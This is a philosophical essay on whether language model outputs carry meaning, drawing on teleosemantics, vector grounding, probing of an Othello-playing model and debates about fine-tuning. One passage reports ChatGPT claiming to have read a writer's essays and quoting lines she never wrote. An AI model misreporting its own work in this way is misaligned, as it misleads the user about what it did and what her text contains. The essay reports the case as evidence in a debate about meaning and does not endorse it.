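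Millikan's definition of reproduction suggests what it would mean for the output to descend from one sense and not the other. If English speakers had always called the side of a river a "brink" and kept "bank" for money, a model trained on their writing would presumably have written "She sat on the brink and fished." If they had instead called the places that hold money "coffers" and kept "bank" for rivers, the model would still have written "bank". The word in its sentence therefore depends on earlier talk about rivers and hardly at all on earlier talk about money.

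Researchers could test this by training two small models. In one model's training text, they could replace "bank" with an invented word in every river passage, and in the other's, in every money passage. The dependence would probably be a matter of degree, since both kinds of passage help teach a model that "bank" is a noun. But children also learn the spelling of "bank" from both.

Sometimes a model's use of a word can't be traced to just one of the word's histories. Asked for any short sentence containing "bank", a model might write "She walked to the bank." Past talk about rivers and past talk about money could each have led to this sentence without the other. Mitchell Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, accepts a similar result for names. A model learns "Aristotle" from texts about the philosopher and texts about the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, and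 in some of its sentences there may be no fact about which man the name stands for. Green points out that people, too, are sometimes ambiguous without knowing it. An ambiguous sentence still has a meaning, since "She walked to the bank" is about a walk even though it leaves open where she went.

A pun is different because it needs both words. Suppose a model writes, "Anglers must be rich, because they spend all day at the bank." The joke wouldn't work if English speakers used different words for the riverside and the place that holds money, so "bank" in this sentence descends from both lineages. Stone and Stojnić observe that "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" can't be about the emperor in its first half and a pet aardvark named Napoleon in its second. The pun is consistent with this because the reader gets two complete readings of the sentence, each using one sense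 of "bank". It is harder to reconcile with their account, in which producing a word means selecting a single item.

### "I", "here" and "that"

Even a clear lineage doesn't fully determine what some words refer to. For centuries, English speakers have copied from one another a rule that "here" directs hearers to a place near the speaker, but the rule doesn't specify which place. Millikan herself treats "this" as leaving room for improvisation. The speaker has the hearer's knowledge and viewpoint in mind, and the hearer, beyond a few cues, "is often pretty much on his own". Origgi and Sperber call this account highly Gricean. If it is right, a model's "this" would need something that copying alone can't supply.

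Grindrod recognises that context-sensitive words, like ambiguous ones, seem to need an intention to settle what they express, which could bring back the requirement of a mind. For ambiguity, he mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later events, such as how a conversation continues, can settle what a word referred to. This might help when a user asks which bridge the chatbot meant and it answers, but it won't help with a single reply that nobody follows up.

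Stone and Stojnić think that the rules of language do more to determine what words refer to than most philosophers suppose. One of their examples is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People judge that the speaker has mistakenly used "her" for Reagan, although the sentence would make sense if "her" referred to Thatcher. Because the two clauses are parallel, the pronoun has to refer to the person named in the same position in the first clause. If pronouns merely gave clues to the speaker's intention, hearers would choose the sensible reading.

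This is good evidence that grammar and the structure of a conversation can override what a speaker has in mind. But the rules don't always leave a single reading. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz was responding to the tickling, and to Stanley if the two acts are merely parallel. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could object that only an intention decides between these readings. For a model, it is again better to look at what shaped the output. If the model went on to write that Phil had deserved it, the processing that produced both sentences may well have treated "him" as Phil. If the processing didn't treat "him" as either man, the sentence would remain ambiguous.

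Words that point beyond the text are harder. When a chatbot writes "It is raining here", the rule for "here" is that it refers to the speaker's location. That could be the data centre running the program, or there may be no such place. "I" could refer to the trained network, the program running in this one conversation, or the character that developers have trained it to present. Earlier speakers never had to distinguish these, so their usage doesn't determine which one is meant. "That" is easier when it refers to something already mentioned or something in a photograph the user has supplied. So the inherited rule often gives a word a referent, but doesn't guarantee one.

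### Is sensitivity to grammar enough?

Green argues that chatbot output has public meaning, and his argument doesn't rely on intentions or lineages. He borrows the idea of a phatic act from the philosopher J. L. Austin. To perform one is to utter words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar, with or without understanding them. Green could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it consists of a noun and a verb, and his words would still mean that the dog barks and could be true or false. If dust settled in the shape of the same letters, it would not form words, because grammar had no influence on the pattern. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words carry their standard meanings.

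Grindrod is surely right that a lack of communicative intent doesn't by itself deprive words of public meaning. He finds the opposite inference in Bender's work on stochastic parrots. But public meaning doesn't show that whatever produced the words has a mind. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out about Grindrod's argument, even if Millikan's theory is true and applies to models, it gives no reason to attribute mental properties to them.

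As an answer to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, however, Green's argument begs the question. Austin defined a phatic act as uttering words that belong to a certain vocabulary, and uttering them as belonging to it. The dispute is over whether a model's strings belong to English rather than some other possible language. Sensitivity to grammar can't settle this, because a language with the same grammar and different meanings would require the same sensitivity. Green's "Mbwa anabweka" is Swahili because his use of it goes back to Swahili speakers. The argument works once this is added, but it then depends mostly on the history of the words. Grammar matters mainly for new sentences, where the producer has to reproduce a pattern as well as individual words.

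### Meaning as make-believe

If model outputs are meaningless, we need to explain why people can read and learn from them. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, suggests that users engage in make-believe. He builds on Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which a prop determines what people are to imagine, whatever its maker intended. If an actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience is to imagine a dagger. Similarly, readers of a chatbot's text are to imagine that someone has written meaningful sentences.

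Mallory wants to avoid concluding that all these readers are deluded. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him build it, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion, but Mallory thinks she was more likely absorbed in a fiction, like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies. Make-believe can also help people learn about the world. For example, people talk as if a pocket calculator answered their questions, and they trust its outputs because they reliably match the correct sums.

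Hattiangadi and Schoubye similarly say that readers pretend a competent speaker produced the text and so give it an "ersatz" meaning. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it replies that a bat can. Readers take "bat" to mean the animal because that reading is relevant and likely to teach them something. But on this view, someone who took the reply to be about cricket bats would not, strictly speaking, have misunderstood it, since there was nothing to understand. That is hard to accept. On the lineage account, this reader is wrong about which word it is, because people's past talk about animals led to the reply.

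Make-believe explains the speaker that readers imagine more convincingly than it explains what the words mean. In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published her exchanges with ChatGPT about which of her essays to send to a literary agent. Stone and Stojnić use them to argue that even critics of chatbots rely on the ordinary meanings of the chatbots' words. ChatGPT told Guinzburg that it was reading every word and quoted lines that it said had stayed with it, but it had not retrieved the essays and the lines were not hers. She may have played along for a while with the idea of an attentive editor. But to find out that the replies were false, she had to give the sentences their ordinary English meaning and compare them with what she had written.

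## Does training give a model meanings of its own?

ChatGPT's statements to Guinzburg about her essays were false in the ordinary meanings of the words. That doesn't settle whether anything inside the model was about the essays, or about anything else in the world. A telegraph operator could send "The bridge is closed" in Morse code while thinking only of dots and dashes. The telegram would still mean that the bridge is closed, even though the operator's skill concerned only signals. Similarly, a language model's words could have their public meanings while its internal states represented only text, or nothing at all.

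A model copies its words from people, but not its internal states. If those states have functions, the functions probably come from training, which keeps or changes the states according to how well they help with a task, much as natural selection kept hearts that pumped blood. The model's outputs could also get derived functions from its designers' purposes, as a chameleon's new colour pattern gets one from the mechanism that produces it.

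### Is prediction only about words?

In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin used teleosemantics to argue that language models' outputs were unlikely to be meaningful. Grindrod, who defends a version of the argument, notes that Butlin has since modified his view.

Frogs' ancestors, for example, survived because their eyes, brains and tongues caught flies, so a frog that shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt misrepresents the dirt as a fly. In pre-training, by contrast, a model succeeds by predicting what people wrote, so its task seems to concern only words. If a reporter wrote that a bridge is closed, the model does equally well by predicting "closed" whether or not the bridge is actually closed.

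Grindrod supports this with his example of the artificial language that refers to nothing. A model could learn to predict text in that language without having anything to represent. He concludes that pre-training doesn't give a model's internal states the functions they would need to represent the world. He can still hold that the model's words are meaningful, because he thinks words and mental states get their meanings in different ways.

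The thought experiment proves less than it seems to. Natural selection would also have worked on a planet without flies, but the eyes of actual frogs still have a function that concerns flies, because function depends on why things succeeded in the actual history. The comparison also shows how models are unusual. Flies fed frogs regardless of what anyone said about flies, whereas a closed bridge could improve a model's score only through what people wrote about it. Can training select a state for tracking the bridge when the bridge affects the score only indirectly?

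### Two conditions for representing the world

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière have argued since 2023 that training can give a language model meanings of its own. They take their problem from Stevan Harnad, who asked in 1990 how anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which defines each word only with other Chinese words. The final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for a model's internal states to be about the world. The states must carry information about the world through suitable causal links, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information.

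Information is easy to find, since smoke carries information about fire just because fire causes it. Text carries information about the world because people write about what they see and do. A model is connected to the world only through those people, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium either and can still think about it.

Functions are harder to establish, and here they rely mainly on fine-tuning. Suppose judges choose the more truthful of two answers, again and again, and training makes answers like the chosen ones more probable. If some internal state helped to produce true answers because it carried information about bridges, training preserves it for that reason. Such a state can also misrepresent. A chatbot that sometimes gets bridges wrong can still have states about bridges, just as the frog that snaps at dirt has states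 about flies.

They argue more tentatively that pre-training alone is sometimes enough. People can report a bridge closure in thousands of ways. A model that memorised every report would need far more of its parameters than one that tracked the closure and predicted the likely wording from it. Training therefore favours states that track the hidden causes of text, at least where those causes leave regular traces.

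Their best evidence comes from Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They found that its internal activity encoded the position of the discs. Nanda and colleagues then identified patterns in this activity that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player about to move. When they altered the activity so that a disc changed from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions changed to suit the new position.

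So learning to predict can produce a working model of something that the training text never describes. But as Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge, games are a special case because they have fixed rules and a small, closed set of pieces and positions. In Othello, the list of moves also determines the position, so a state that misrepresents the board also misrepresents the list. By contrast, reports about a bridge don't determine whether it is closed, since everyone who writes about it could be mistaken.

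### Is fine-tuning too marginal?

Grindrod doubts that fine-tuning, which he calls a "relatively marginal procedure", could determine whether a model represents the world. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, did better than earlier fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks without any fine-tuning. Models' strong performance is the reason people ask whether they represent anything, and Grindrod thinks it would be odd if the answer depended on a step that contributes little to that performance.

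Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that performance is a separate matter from representation. Fairly simple organisms have internal states that represent things, and a system could do impressive work without having any. They imagine a model that has only been pre-trained but, by an extraordinary coincidence, has exactly the same settings as a fine-tuned one. The two models would behave identically, but they think the states that got their functions from fine-tuning in one model would lack those functions in the other. Anyone who accepts that functions depend on history should accept this too.

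Grindrod's description of fine-tuning may also be out of date. His evidence stops at GPT-3. He expected the same to hold for GPT-4, but OpenAI's technical report focused on a version that had already been fine-tuned. In a blog post about the final paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that fine-tuning has become "more and more central" to what models can do. They give no figures for its share of training, or for how much of it is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. They are also defending their own argument, so this is only modest evidence against Grindrod.

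The kind of fine-tuning probably matters more than the amount. When a program checks a model's sums or runs its code, a wrong answer fails even if it would sound right to a reader. A state that helps the model pass such checks is plausibly about numbers, or about what the code does. But training on sums, however long it continued, would not give a state the function of tracking bridges.

### Word contexts and human beliefs

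Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions differ from Millikan's. As Pierre Jacob explains in *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, Millikan denies that carrying information can be a sign's function. A sign's function is one of its effects, whereas the information it carries depends on what caused it. She looks instead at whatever uses the sign, such as the bees that watch a dance. For a language model, the question is what an internal state has to match for the rest of the network to use it successfully.

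Fintan Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies this approach to a much simpler system than a chatbot. An embedding is a list of numbers that gives a word its position in a space like the one in which "king" and "queen" differ as "man" and "woman" do. Mallory began with Word2Vec, an algorithm by Tomas Mikolov, according to Umeå University's announcement of an earlier talk he gave under the same title. Word2Vec trains a small network to predict missing words from the words around them, and the connection strengths it learns for each word become that word's embedding.

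The network can use the embedding of "bridge" successfully if the embedding matches the contexts in which the word occurs, even if it matches nothing about bridges. Mallory therefore concludes that embeddings describe facts about the contexts in which words appear.

A mathematical result supports this reading. As Grindrod mentions, Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that one version of Word2Vec in effect compresses a large table of how strongly each word goes with each context. The table uses a measure called pointwise mutual information:

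PMI(*w*, *c*) = log [*P*(*w*, *c*) / (*P*(*w*) × *P*(*c*))]

Here *P*(*w*, *c*) is the probability of finding the word *w* with the context word *c*, and *P*(*w*) and *P*(*c*) are the probabilities of finding each of them at all. With logarithms to base 2, the value is 3 if "river" occurs near "bridge" eight times as often as chance would predict, and 0 if it occurs there exactly as often as predicted. The formula uses only the probabilities of words and does not refer to rivers or bridges.

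Mallory also classes embeddings as what Millikan calls "pushmi-pullyu" representations, which describe and direct at once. The bees' dance is an example, since it reports where the nectar is and sends bees there. An embedding presumably does something similar by recording a word's contexts and steering the network's predictions. Mallory argues that changes between embeddings correspond to changes in what they represent, just as a change in the angle of the dance corresponds to a change in the direction of the nectar. The step from "king" to "queen", for example, might correspond to a shift towards contexts with more "she" and "her".

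This doesn't settle what goes on inside a large language model. In a later piece, *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory argues that such models contain several kinds of representation, partly because their attention mechanism can use the relations between embeddings as well as the embeddings themselves. Iwan Williams, in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), considers internal states whose relations to one another mirror relations between real things, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Williams doesn't think this correspondence is enough by itself for representation, but considers it a serious possibility that models trained on text represent the real world in this way.

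*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues more sceptically that current models have serious trouble meeting the requirement for a suitable selection history. On its account, a pre-trained model's internal states represent statistics about which pieces of text occur together. Fine-tuning then shifts these states towards representing human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their judgements of the model's answers.

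Raters' beliefs might matter more than facts. Suppose a model's raters have all read an old news story and think that a bridge is closed when it has reopened. They will give "The bridge is closed" a high rating, and training will strengthen whatever states led to that answer. The comparison with the frog favours the ICML paper here, because a frog gets no food from dirt that looks like a fly, whereas training rewards a false answer that raters believe as much as a true one.

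Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that raters' beliefs are mostly true and that developers ask for truthful answers because they want the truth. That is reasonable about what developers want, but when raters believe something false, their ratings reflect that belief. The ICML paper therefore seems right about ratings that nobody checks against the facts. It is less convincing about computer code, which runs or crashes whatever people think.

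Robots may be another exception. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention recent systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn from images, language and records of movement together. In their view, training keeps some of these systems' internal states because those states help to choose actions that succeed in the physical world. Visual input alone wouldn't have this effect, because a model that only learns to match photographs with captions succeeds by finding the right caption, and its task may involve nothing more.

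The ICML paper argues that a system can understand things, in a way that is relevant to the world, without having states directed at the world, so it doesn't conclude that models lack understanding. Its analysis and Mallory's are both compatible with a model's words having their public meanings. If the state that leads a model to write "bridge" represents only the contexts in which the word appears, that helps explain how the model chose the word, but the word still gets its meaning from its lineage, as the words in the telegram did.

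The meaning of the output should not depend on the internal state in this way. Suppose fine-tuning has made some state represent what people believe about the bridge. If "The bridge is closed" took its meaning from that state, the sentence would be true whenever people believed the bridge was closed, even if they were mistaken. But when they are mistaken, the sentence is false, because it is an English sentence about a bridge, whatever the internal state represents.

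### What the designers wanted

Wheeler gives designers the role that others give to training. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* he argues that ChatGPT's sentences have meaning and truth because its designers built it to produce true sentences relevant to people's questions. He compares ChatGPT to his thermostat, which displays the temperature and so displays a truth, though it has no intentions. He also imagines that he and his son, both called Samuel, share an e-mail account and receive a "Message for SAMUEL" from a bank's program. The name refers to whichever of them filled in the bank's form, even if nobody was thinking of either man when the program sent the message.

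Wheeler describes this as a proper function "in Millikan's terms". More exactly, it is a derived proper function, because it comes from the designers' purpose, as a screwdriver in Jacob's example gets the function of driving one particular screw from the person using it. When a chatbot tells a driver that the bridge is closed, the sentence has its ordinary stabilizing function of producing a true belief, and it also has the derived function of answering this driver's question truthfully. (Chatbots may be acquiring direct functions as well, to the extent that developers copy earlier designs because they served users.)

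Suppose the owner of a toll tunnel has a chatbot built to persuade drivers to pay to use it. The chatbot writes "The bridge is closed" whenever that is likely to persuade them, and its designers don't care whether the sentence is true. If the sentence could be true or false only because the designers wanted the chatbot to tell the truth, it would be neither, and a driver who found the bridge open could not complain that the chatbot had told her something false. Wheeler could answer that the designers did want the chatbot to use English sentences with their usual meanings, as a means of persuasion. That is plausible, but the designers would then be relying on meanings the sentences already had, as the smuggler did when lying to the police.

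A model built to write fiction raises a different difficulty. Its designers want good stories, so it hasn't failed if it writes that a bridge is closed and no such bridge exists. Readers still need "bridge" to mean a bridge, or they couldn't follow the plot. The designers' purpose explains why a false sentence is a failure in a chatbot that gives directions and not in one that writes novels, but it doesn't explain what the sentence means in either case.

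A model can also be trained with no communicative purpose at all. Suppose an engineer pre-trains one on ordinary English text only to test the speed of a new chip, and intends no one to read its output. The model continues the opening of a traffic bulletin with "The bridge is closed", and it might continue the opening of a thriller the same way. Nobody designed it to tell the truth or even to communicate, so its sentences have no derived function of informing anyone. But it learned its words and grammar from people who used them to inform one another. If that is enough for it to inherit their meanings, a colleague who happens to see the sentence is reading meaningful English.
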